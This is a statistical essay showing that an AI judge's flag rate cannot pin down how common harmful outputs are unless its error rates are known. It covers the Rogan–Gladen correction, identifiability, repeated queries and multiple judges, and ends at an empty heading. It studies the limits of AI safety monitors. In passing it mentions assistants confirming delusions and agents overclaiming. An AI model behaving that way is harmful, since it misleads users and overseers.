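# Why an AI judge's verdicts alone cannot reveal how common harm is when the judge's error rates are unknown

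## What an AI judge's flag rate measures

An AI judge is a language model that reads another model's outputs and gives a verdict on each. Developers use judges because people cannot read millions of conversations, and are often not allowed to for privacy reasons. Some judges mark answers right or wrong, and some pick the better of two replies. A judge that looks for harm labels each output harmful (a flag) or not harmful. The share of outputs it flags is simple to compute, but people can easily mistake it for the share that are actually harmful.

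Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a figure of this kind in January 2026. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran model classifiers over 1,499,397 conversations from one week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 for several patterns on a scale from none to severe. One pattern was "reality distortion potential", whose severe level covers conversations in which the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. The classifiers put 0.076% of all conversations, about 1,140, at that level. The paper estimates that the same rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

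How far we can trust the 0.076% figure depends on how often the classifiers err, and the paper gives little evidence about that. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in all. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the human in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often the model rates an innocuous conversation severe or misses a severe one. The 50 conversations could hardly have established those rates, since they came from user-feedback data and the team had deliberately oversampled severe cases. If the classifiers wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce about 750 of the 1,140 flags among the 1.5 million conversations, and a check on 50 conversations would very probably miss it. The paper's error bars, which run from roughly 0.072% to 0.080%, cover only sampling error,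 so they would be just as narrow if most of the flags were wrong.

### Prevalence, error rates and the flag rate

Take a judge that reads 10,000 outputs and flags 500 of them, or 5%. Suppose for the moment that somebody also knows the truth about every output, and that the counts are these:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 105 | 395 | 500 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
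| All | 125 | 9,875 | 10,000 |

The *harm prevalence*, written π, is the true share of harmful outputs in a defined body of traffic. Here it is 125 in 10,000, or 1.25%. The traffic needs defining because a prevalence for "Claude conversations" depends heavily on the mix of topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe ratings in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development.

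Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, here 105/125 = 0.84. *Specificity* (Sp) is the probability that it clears a harmless one, here 9,480/9,875 = 0.96. The false-positive rate is 1 − Sp = 0.04.

*Youden's J* combines the two as J = Se + Sp − 1. This equals Se − (1 − Sp), the rate at which the judge flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. A perfect judge has J = 1, and this one has J = 0.80. A judge that flagged one output in twenty at random would also flag 5%, but with Se = 0.05, Sp = 0.95 and J = 0. A judge is "better than chance" when its J is above zero.

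The *flag rate* q is the share of outputs that the judge flags in the long run. It follows from the other quantities by counting. Out of N outputs, πN are harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives

q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

With the numbers in the table, that is 0.0125 × 0.84 + 0.9875 × 0.04 = 0.0105 + 0.0395 = 0.05. Collecting the terms in π turns the equation into a straight line:

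q = (1 − Sp) + J·π.

If none of the traffic were harmful, the judge would still flag 4% of it. Each percentage point of harmful traffic adds 0.8 percentage points to the flag rate.

In the table, 395 of the 500 flags are false, although the judge clears 96% of harmless outputs. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 79 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless outputs produces more flags than a high detection rate on harmful ones. Doctors meet the same problem when they test for rare diseases, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws the comparison in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among 10,000 people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag the one sick person and about 100 healthy ones.

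In that post, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially. The footnote also describes a trade-off between recall, also called sensitivity, and precision, the share of flags that are right (105/500, or 21%, in the table above). OpenAI reports neither, so readers cannot work out how much of the 0.07% is false alarms.

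### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If somebody does know Se and Sp, the straight line can be run backwards. Subtract the false-positive rate from the flag rate, then divide by J:

π = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

For the judge that flags 5%, with Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96, the numerator is 0.01 and the denominator is 0.80. This gives a prevalence of 1.25%, which matches the table. The raw flag rate was four times the actual prevalence.

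The correction is sensitive to small changes in specificity when the false-positive rate is close to the flag rate, as it is here. If the true specificity were 0.955, half a percentage point lower, the same 5% flag rate would correct to about 0.6%, half the earlier answer. With a specificity of 0.94, the formula returns −1.3%. Prevalence can't be negative, so this result shows that the error rates don't fit the flag rate, since a judge with those error rates would flag more than 5% of outputs however common harm was. When J is zero, the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, so its flag rate doesn't depend on π and the formula divides by zero.

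The formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive results is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment now named after them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that Rogan and Gladen also said a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which means J is above zero.

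Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people (Se = 0.941) and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people (Sp = 0.969). Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. The reduction depends entirely on one false positive among the 32 uninfected people, and the corrected estimate's standard error, 3.7 percentage points, is larger than the estimate.

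Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which first circulated in November 2025. Their judge marks answers correct or incorrect, so a positive verdict means "correct" and the unknown is a model's accuracy instead of a rate of harm, but the algebra is the same. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the same equation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and treat the judge's errors as a classical measurement-error problem. They note that corrections of this type had recently been used mostly in medicine, for instance to estimate how many people had caught COVID-19.

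Lee and colleagues also worked out which way an uncorrected rate errs. In the notation used for harm, the flag rate is too high whenever

π < (1 − Sp)/[(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)],

and too low above that point. Their own example is a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It flatters any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and undersells any model above it. For the harm judge with Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96 the crossing point is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Serious harm is normally much rarer than that, so this judge would nearly always overstate it. A judge with far fewer false positives and many misses would understate it, though, and the flag rate does not show which kind of judge produced it.

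### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The correction treats Se and Sp as known. Someone who is unsure of them can use Bayesian statistics to describe that uncertainty with probabilities.

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads. The *prior* is a probability distribution for p before any toss, and a person with no opinion might spread it evenly from 0 to 1. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses for each possible value of p. For a particular sequence of six heads and four tails, it is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, which is largest at p = 0.6. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution for p after the tosses.

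After those ten tosses the posterior is still wide. Its 95% *credible interval*, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.31 to 0.83. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses it runs from 0.57 to 0.63, and after 60,000 heads in 100,000 from 0.597 to 0.603. The prior matters less as the number of tosses grows. Someone might start out fairly convinced that the coin is fair, as if they had already seen 100 tosses split evenly. After the 100,000 tosses, their posterior mean would be 0.5999, compared with 0.6000 for the person who started with no opinion.

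Veterinary epidemiologists apply the same rules to imperfect tests. UC Davis' *True Prevalence from Apparent Prevalence* analyzes a hypothetical sample of 100 chickens, none of which tests positive for salmonella. Under the prior, the test's specificity is almost certainly 1, its sensitivity is probably between 0.30 and 0.70, and every prevalence from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The posterior for prevalence has a mean of 2.2% and a 95% interval from 0.05% to 8.8%, much narrower than the prior.

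The hundred test results did not narrow the estimate of sensitivity, whose standard deviation was 0.121 in the prior and 0.125 in the posterior. The tight estimate of prevalence depended on a prior that nearly fixed the specificity and kept the sensitivity well away from zero.

### When nobody knows the error rates

Verdicts can be used to estimate the flag rate q, just as tosses can be used to estimate a coin's chance of heads. If a judge flags 5% of 10,000 independently sampled outputs, q lies within about 0.4 of a percentage point of 5%. With a million outputs, the margin falls to about 0.04. But q depends on the harm rate π as well as on the judge's Se and Sp, and verdict counts alone cannot separate the three. In the table, the judge flagged 500 outputs in a sample that contained 125 harmful ones. A judge with Se = 0.81 and Sp = 0.99 would also flag 500 out of 10,000 if 500 of them were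 harmful, since it would catch 405 of those and wrongly flag 95 of the rest.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can distinguish these two cases if the error rates are known, but often they are not. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the lack of good information on sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction, even in medicine, where validation studies are routine. Anthropic and OpenAI published their rates without either number. The question is then whether any number of additional verdicts can narrow the range of possible values for π when Se and Sp are unknown, and what a Bayesian would believe about π if they cannot.

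## Why verdict counts cannot fix the prevalence

More verdicts cannot narrow the range of possible prevalences. The same flag rate is compatible with every prevalence from 0 to 100%, even if we know the judge is better than chance.

### Three worlds with a 5% flag rate

Suppose somebody draws n outputs at random from the traffic and the judge gives one verdict on each. Each draw has probability q of a flag, so the number of flags k follows a binomial distribution:

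P(k flags) = C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k), where q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. For a fixed k, this is the likelihood of the three unknowns. They appear in it only through q, so two sets of values with the same q give the same probability to every possible count.

Here are three sets of values with q = 5%:

| World | π | Se | Sp | Expected result for 10,000 outputs |
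|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0% | any value | 0.95 | 500 false flags |
| Perfect judge | 5% | 1 | 1 | 500 correct flags |
| Missed harm | 10% | 0.50 | 1 | 500 correct flags and 500 harmful outputs cleared |

In all three worlds, the probability of exactly 500 flags in 10,000 outputs is about 1.8%, and the probability of exactly 480 is about 1.2%. The likelihood ratio between any two of the worlds is always 1, however many outputs the judge reads. Yet the practical difference is large. With no harm, every flag wastes a reviewer's time, while in the missed-harm world twice as many outputs are harmful as are flagged.

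The same problem arises in medical testing. In *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) point out that a single test leaves three unknowns, but the data have only one degree of freedom because the number of positives fixes the number of negatives. They used data from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examinations found the parasite *Strongyloides* in 24.7% of them, while a blood test was positive for 77.2%. Whatever the true rate was, at least one of these figures was wrong by 26 percentage points or more. A clinic that ran only one of the tests could not have learned this from its results.

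The no-harm world also has a real counterpart in an antibody survey from Santa Clara County. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalysed the survey and found that a prevalence of 0% was plausible if the test's false-positive rate was high enough. Its preferred interval excludes 0%, partly because common sense rules out a county with no infections, which is a good reason but doesn't come from the test results.

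### Identifiability

This problem is formally called non-identifiability. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual definition, which is that a parameter is identifiable if the mapping from its values to distributions of the data is injective, meaning that two different values never produce the same distribution. A coin's chance of heads is identifiable in this sense, but the judge's three unknowns are not, because the three worlds above have different values for them and give the same distribution of verdicts.

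Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, grades the failure. Let A be the set of parameter values whose data distribution some other parameter value also produces. Then a model is

- *fully identified* if A is empty;
- *essentially identified* if A is not empty but the prior gives it probability zero;
- *nonidentified* if the prior gives A a positive probability.

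A failure confined to a few exceptional values may not matter, depending on the prior. Someone whose prior gives those values no probability can still expect to learn the truth from a large enough sample.

The prevalence π is essentially identified, for example, when some of the outputs the judge has assessed are labelled. Its verdicts on outputs known to be harmful determine Se, and its verdicts on outputs known to be harmless determine Sp. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives π unless J is exactly zero, and J = 0 has zero probability under a prior that spreads its probability smoothly over the error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues accordingly assume J ≠ 0 when they derive the large-sample behaviour of the corrected estimate.

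Without labels, A is the whole parameter space, because for any values of π, Se and Sp, infinitely many other combinations give the same q. Any prior over these parameters therefore gives A probability one, so the model is nonidentified in Gustafson's sense.

This problem would remain even without sampling error. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know the parameter if we knew the population the data came from. If we knew the population of verdicts, we would know that q is exactly 5%, but we still could not tell the three worlds apart.

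*Weak identification* is a different problem, in which a quantity is only barely identified, so estimates from ordinary samples are poor and the usual standard errors are misleading. Lewbel describes it as a finite-sample problem that goes away when the sample is large enough. A poor judge with known error rates can cause a similar problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how well seven open-weight models judged whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. The smallest, with one billion parameters, had error rates that added up to 0.908, so its J was only about 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 in the Rogan–Gladen formula multiplies any error in the flag rate by about 11. Collecting roughly 120 times as many verdicts could make up for that, but no number of verdicts is enough when the error rates are unknown.

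A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and assumptions exclude some of its values but leave more than one. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call the remaining values the identified set, which is also known as the *identification region*. The prevalence π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp are partially identified as a combination. For example, a 5% flag rate excludes Se = 0.84 with Sp = 0.90, because that judge would flag at least 10% of outputs. Mattner and Mattner (2010), in *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test*, prove that the region for one test consists of exactly the combinations that satisfy the flag-rate equation. But the prevalence on its own is not partially identified, because every value of π appears in that region.

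Verdict counts can rule out most possibilities without narrowing the prevalence. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, considers a classifier that sorts ten items into two classes, a and b. Before anyone looks at its answers, there are 286 possible scorecards, each giving the true number of a's and how many items of each class the classifier got right. Suppose it answers "a" four times and "b" six times. Between zero and four of the "a" answers can be right, and between zero and six of the "b" answers, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 scorecards. For the judge that flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, the verdict counts reduce the possible scorecards from about 167 billion to about 4.8 million, but the number of harmful outputs in the sample can still be anything from 0 to 10,000.

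### Every prevalence fits

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result in one line. Let p be the distribution of whatever the judge reports, f₁ its distribution for harmful outputs and f₀ its distribution for harmless ones. The three are related by

p = (1 − π)·f₀ + π·f₁.

For any prevalence π between 0 and 1, setting f₀ = f₁ = p makes the right-hand side (1 − π)p + πp = p, so the equation holds. The identification region for π is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 1.

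For single verdicts, this means Se = q and 1 − Sp = q. A judge that flags 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones will flag 5% of any mix of the two. The proof requires only that our assumptions allow f₀ and f₁ to be equal. Under that condition, it holds for any sample size and also covers repeated queries and panels of judges.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer value this for the discipline it imposes on applied work and do not present it as new mathematics. The obvious objection is that the proof relies on a useless judge (J = 0), and that nobody would deploy a judge that flags outputs at random.

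### Assuming that the judge is better than chance

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the prevalence could still be anywhere in [0, 1] if we assume only that the judge is at least as likely to flag harmful outputs as harmless ones. Several more elaborate ordering assumptions also fail to narrow this range, because they still allow the two rates to be equal.

So suppose that J is strictly above zero. Take any π strictly between 0 and 1, and a small positive number ε, and consider a judge with

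Se = q + ε(1 − π) and 1 − Sp = q − επ.

Its flag rate is

π[q + ε(1 − π)] + (1 − π)[q − επ] = q + επ(1 − π) − επ(1 − π) = q.

Its J is Se − (1 − Sp) = ε(1 − π) + επ = ε, so the judge is better than chance, and the flag rate is unchanged. To keep both rates between 0 and 1, ε can't exceed the smaller of q/π and (1 − q)/(1 − π). Both limits are positive when q is 5%, so a suitable positive ε always exists.

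With q = 5% and ε = 0.04, the construction gives these judges:

| π | Se | 1 − Sp | J | Largest J possible at this π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.96% | 4.96% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The two extreme prevalences, 0 and 1, also remain possible. If π = 0, the judge's false-positive rate must be 5%, and its sensitivity can be anything above that. If π = 1, its sensitivity must be 5%, and its false-positive rate can be anything below that. Assuming J > 0 therefore rules out many possible judges but does not rule out any prevalence.

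A better reply, suggested by the last column of the table, is that a decent judge has a J far above 0.04. This is often true, but anyone who assumes it is using evidence about the judge that the verdict counts don't contain. In Zhang and Martinez's tests, the five models with eight billion parameters or more had J between about 0.82 and 0.91, but they know this because people had already labelled the answers. The task was also checking answers against a reference, and a model that is good at this may be worse at recognising harm in ordinary conversations.

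How tightly the prevalence can be bounded depends on the size of the assumed gap between Se and the false-positive rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer consider the assumption that, for single verdicts, Se is at least q + ε and the false-positive rate is at most q − ε, for some stated ε. With q = 5% and ε = 0.01, their formulas put the prevalence between about 1% and 83%. As ε shrinks towards zero, the interval expands towards the full range. They recommend this assumption only as a sensitivity analysis unless there is independent support for it. Assuming only that the judge is "better than chance" gives no bound, because it doesn't specify ε.

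### Swapping harmful and harmless

Why, then, do many papers on imperfect tests treat "better than chance" as the assumption that settles identification? The reason is a symmetry. Replace

- π with 1 − π,
- Se with 1 − Sp,
- Sp with 1 − Se.

The flag rate becomes (1 − π)(1 − Sp) + π·Se, which is q with its two terms in the opposite order. J becomes (1 − Sp) + (1 − Se) − 1 = −J.

The judge with π = 1.25%, Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96 therefore has a mirror image with π = 98.75%, Se = 0.04 and Sp = 0.16. In the mirror image, nearly all the traffic is harmful, and the judge flags harmless outputs far more often than harmful ones. The mirror image swaps the names "harmful" and "harmless" without changing any verdict.

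Gustafson calls this a trivial kind of nonidentifiability and removes it by requiring Se + Sp > 1 for each test. He considers the restriction very mild because we can usually rule out in advance that a test is worse than chance. Zhang and Martinez impose the same restriction on language-model judges and note that it keeps exactly one member of each mirrored pair.

Their models use several ratings of each item and make assumptions about how the ratings depend on one another. In those models, the symmetry can be the only obstacle left, and requiring J > 0 then removes it. With one verdict per output, the symmetry is a minor part of the problem. Requiring J > 0 still leaves every prevalence possible, because the construction above gives a judge with J > 0 for each one.

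### Why a valid confidence set has to be nearly useless

A 95% *confidence set* for π is a set of values, computed from the verdicts, that contains the true prevalence in at least 95% of samples, whichever of the worlds under consideration is the real one. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this guarantee forces the set to be almost as large as possible, however it is computed.

**Theorem.** Suppose that for every flag rate q and every prevalence t from 0 to 1, the worlds under consideration include one in which the prevalence is t and the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate q. If a confidence set contains the true prevalence with probability at least 95% in all of these worlds, then its expected length is at least 0.95, whatever the flag rate. If the set is also always an interval, it equals [0, 1] with probability at least 90%.

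The proof has three steps, plus one more for intervals.

1. Fix q and t, and take the world with prevalence t and a judge that flags everything at rate q. By assumption this world is under consideration, so the coverage guarantee applies to it: the confidence set contains t with probability at least 95%. This step uses both the guarantee and the assumption about which worlds are included.

2. In that world, the verdicts are independent draws with probability q of a flag. The value of t has no effect on them. So, for one and the same distribution of verdicts, the set contains t with probability at least 95%, and this holds for each t between 0 and 1. This step uses non-identification, since if the verdicts depended on t, each prevalence would come with its own distribution of data and the guarantees could not be combined.

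3. The length of a set is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of an indicator that equals 1 when t is in the set and 0 when it isn't. The expected length is therefore the integral of the probability that t is in the set. That probability is at least 0.95 everywhere, so the integral is at least 0.95. Here the proof needs only the rule that lets us exchange an expectation and an integral of non-negative quantities (Tonelli's theorem).

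4. If the set is always an interval, apply step 2 to t = 0 and t = 1. The interval misses 0 with probability at most 5%, and misses 1 with probability at most 5%, so it contains both with probability at least 90%. An interval within [0, 1] that contains both ends is the whole of [0, 1].

The number of verdicts, n, appears in none of these steps. A million verdicts buy no reduction in the guaranteed length.

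The worlds in step 1 again contain a useless judge, but for single verdicts with q strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem still holds if we require J > 0. For each t, the construction with ε gives a judge that is better than chance and has exactly the same flag rate. We can use those worlds in step 1 instead, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The bound of 0.95 cannot be improved, because a procedure that ignores the verdicts achieves it. This procedure reports [0, 1] with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise. The reported set contains the true prevalence exactly 95% of the time in every world, and its expected length is 0.95. No procedure that uses the verdicts can offer the same guarantee with a shorter expected length.

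By contrast, the usual interval around a flag rate is about 4.6% to 5.4% for 500 flags in 10,000 outputs. This interval works for q. It would also work for π in the perfect-judge world, where π equals q, but it would almost never contain the true value of π in the no-harm world or the missed-harm world.

Econometricians had already met related limits. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) discusses theorems by Gleser and Hwang (1987) and Dufour (1997) showing that the coverage of certain confidence sets cannot be controlled. Their examples include ratios of regression coefficients, where the denominator may be close to zero, and weak instruments, which are variables meant to identify an effect but barely related to its cause. The Rogan–Gladen formula is also a ratio, with J as its denominator. In those older problems, the difficulty comes from parameter values at or near a point where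 identification fails. With unlabelled verdicts, identification fails everywhere, so the interval for the prevalence is no shorter with a judge whose J is 0.9 than with one whose J is 0.01, unless somebody already knows which of the two they have.

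## Whether repeated queries, finer scores or more judges help

One verdict per output gives one equation, for the flag rate, with three unknowns: π, Se and Sp. Before paying experts to label outputs, a developer might try to get more equations by asking the same judge several times, asking for a score, splitting the traffic into groups or adding judges. Each method adds equations, but most also add unknowns.

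How many unknowns extra verdicts add often depends on whether we assume they are *conditionally independent* given the truth. This means that among harmful outputs, knowing one verdict on an output doesn't help predict another verdict on it, and the same holds among harmless outputs. Two independent judges with sensitivities of 0.84 and 0.70 would both flag 0.84 × 0.70 ≈ 59% of harmful outputs. Independent judges can still agree often, because their verdicts both depend on whether the output is harmful, but they make the same mistake only as often as chance predicts.

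The table gives the count for each design, assuming that a judge's error rates are the same in every group. Each proportion that the data can determine counts as one equation. For example, an output queried ten times can receive from 0 to 10 flags. The shares of outputs with each of these eleven totals must add up to one, so they give ten equations.

| Design | Equations | Unknowns with independence | Unknowns without it |
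|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one verdict | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One judge, asked M times | M | 3 | 2M + 1 |
| One judge, score with L levels | L − 1 | 2L − 1 | 2L − 1 |
| One judge, K groups | K | K + 2 | K + 2 |
| Two judges | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two judges, two groups | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three judges | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Four judges | 15 | 9 | 31 |

### Asking the same judge again

If repeated verdicts were independent, three queries per output would be enough to determine the prevalence. Harmful outputs would collect many flags and harmless ones few, so the flag counts would form two humps, and the share of outputs in the upper hump would give the prevalence. Zhang and Martinez state this as a theorem in which the data determine the prevalence and both error rates if each item has at least three independent ratings and J > 0.

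A judge that misreads an output once tends to misread it again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave each of 774 agent transcripts to the same judge eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Verdicts were less steady in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. More calls make the verdict more stable, but it can still be wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, notes that agreement across repeated samples at one prompt measures only the randomness in how the model generates its answer.

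Suppose the judge that flags 500 of 10,000 outputs reviews each output ten times and gives the same verdict every time. It then flags 500 outputs ten times each and never flags the other 9,500. An analysis that assumes the judge's errors are independent across reviews will fit these counts exactly with a prevalence of 5% and a judge that never errs, even if all 500 flagged outputs are harmless.

Real judges come close to this. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, ten per item, and measured the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same item. On the items they drew from a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, or between 1.07 and 1.81. When ρ is at least 0.50, no number of queries can provide more information than two independent verdicts.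 The statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 settings they tried, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value computed from human labels in all 42.

One proposed model treats ρ as a fourth unknown. Four queries per item are not always enough for this model, but five are, for almost all values of the unknowns. On the balanced data, its nominal 95% intervals for prevalence contained the true value 90% of the time. This improvement depends on an assumption about how the probability of a flag varies between items. The model requires these probabilities to follow one beta distribution among harmful items and another among harmless ones, with the same ρ for both. If a judge consistently flags one small class of harmless outputs and clears the rest, that assumption fails, and the small class looks just like rare harm.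 Without an assumption about the distributions, each extra query adds one equation and two unknowns, so the number of equations falls further behind the number of unknowns.

A majority vote does not help either. If a judge gets a certain kind of output wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three independent calls gets it wrong 78% of the time. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) notes that voting can for this reason increase or reduce the bias in a corrected rate. Rewording the question between calls can expose errors caused by the wording, but a judge that applies a mistaken definition of harm may repeat its error under every wording.

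### Asking for a score

Suppose a judge instead rates outputs on a scale, and rates 80% of them low, 15% medium and 5% high. That gives two equations with five unknowns: the prevalence, two free proportions for the scores of harmful outputs, and two for the scores of harmless outputs.

It seems reasonable to add that harmful outputs tend to score higher. Statisticians have several ways of stating this:

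- *First-order stochastic dominance* means that, for every threshold, harmful outputs are at least as likely as harmless ones to score at or above it.
- A *monotone likelihood ratio* means that f₁(s)/f₀(s), the probability of score s for a harmful output divided by its probability for a harmless one, never falls as s rises. This is the stronger condition and implies the first.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that neither condition excludes any prevalence, because both hold when harmful and harmless outputs have identical score distributions. Requiring the likelihood ratio to rise strictly does not help either, as a version of the earlier construction with ε shows. Let p(s) be the observed share of outputs with score s, and choose a function h(s) that rises with the score and averages zero over all outputs. Then set

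f₁(s) = p(s)·[1 + ε(1 − π)·h(s)] and f₀(s) = p(s)·[1 − επ·h(s)].

Mixing the two in proportions π and 1 − π gives back p(s), since the terms in h cancel. The ratio f₁/f₀ rises strictly with the score, and a small enough ε keeps every probability positive. With ε = 0.5 and h equal to −0.25, 0.8 and 1.6 for the three scores, the construction gives:

| π | Harmful: low / medium / high | Harmless: low / medium / high |
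|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.0% / 20.4% / 8.6% | 81.0% / 14.4% / 4.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% / 18.0% / 7.0% | 85.0% / 12.0% / 3.0% |
| 90% | 79.0% / 15.6% / 5.4% | 89.0% / 9.6% / 1.4% |

All three rows produce 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high scores. Finer scores add information about prevalence once someone has calibrated them against labels, but they do not replace the labels.

When the truth has several levels, the unknowns outnumber the equations by more. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) count 15 unknowns and three equations for one observer who sorts cases into four true grades.

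A team can also break the question into a checklist and see whether the judge's verdicts on the items are consistent with each other. Zhu tested this with 210 constructed answers, each with a ten-item checklist whose correct verdicts were known. A standard index of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only the mix of answers moved the index from 0.01 to 0.68. A team without labels therefore could not tell how much of its index came from the judge and how much from the mix of answers.

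### Splitting the traffic into groups

Suppose the judge flags 3% of conversations on one topic and 7% on another, with the same error rates on both. The equations are

3% = (1 − Sp) + J·π₁ and 7% = (1 − Sp) + J·π₂,

which contain four unknowns. Every further topic brings one equation and one new prevalence, so K groups have K equations and K + 2 unknowns, and the shortfall remains two.

Different flag rates for the two topics still rule out J = 0, because a judge with J = 0 would flag both equally often. If the judge is better than chance, each topic's flag rate must lie between the judge's false-positive rate and its sensitivity, so here the false-positive rate is at most 3% and the sensitivity at least 7%. If the two topics have equal traffic, the overall prevalence must be between 2.1% and 71%. More verdicts will not narrow that range, and it widens towards 0–100% as the two flag rates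 approach each other.

Even this works only if the judge is equally accurate on both topics. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that rated transcripts of web-browsing agents. The judges' sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of transcripts and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. If every group has its own error rates, K groups have 3K unknowns.

### Two judges

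Two judges that each read every output produce four kinds of result: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of these results give only three independent equations, because they sum to one. Even if the judges' errors are independent given whether an output is harmful, there are five unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the prevalence of harm.

The test results from the Cambodian refugees are consistent with very different prevalences. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) reports that 38 people were positive on both tests, 87 on the blood test only, 2 on the stool test only and 35 on neither. If the stool test is perfect, the prevalence is 25%, and the blood test wrongly flagged 87 of 122 uninfected people. If the blood test is perfect, the prevalence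 is 77%, and the stool test missed 87 of 125 infections. Both accounts reproduce the results exactly and satisfy conditional independence. Dendukuri and Joseph also list the possibility that everyone was infected, but that requires dependent errors, because with independent errors about 31 people would have been positive on both tests, not 38.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, obtained as many equations as unknowns by applying two tests to two groups. The second group adds three equations but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings both totals to six. In general, R tests on S groups give (2ᴿ − 1)·S equations and 2R + S unknowns. The method requires conditional independence, error rates that are the same in both groups, and prevalences that differ between them. It also requires J > 0 to exclude the mirror-image solution.

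Hui and Walter's example used two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. The sanatorium study had reported similar miss rates, 3.0% and 3.3%, among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proven by culture. This isn't an independent check, because the same study supplied one of the two groups. The comparison also didn't cover false positives, which matter most when harm is rare. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.

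### What balanced equations cost

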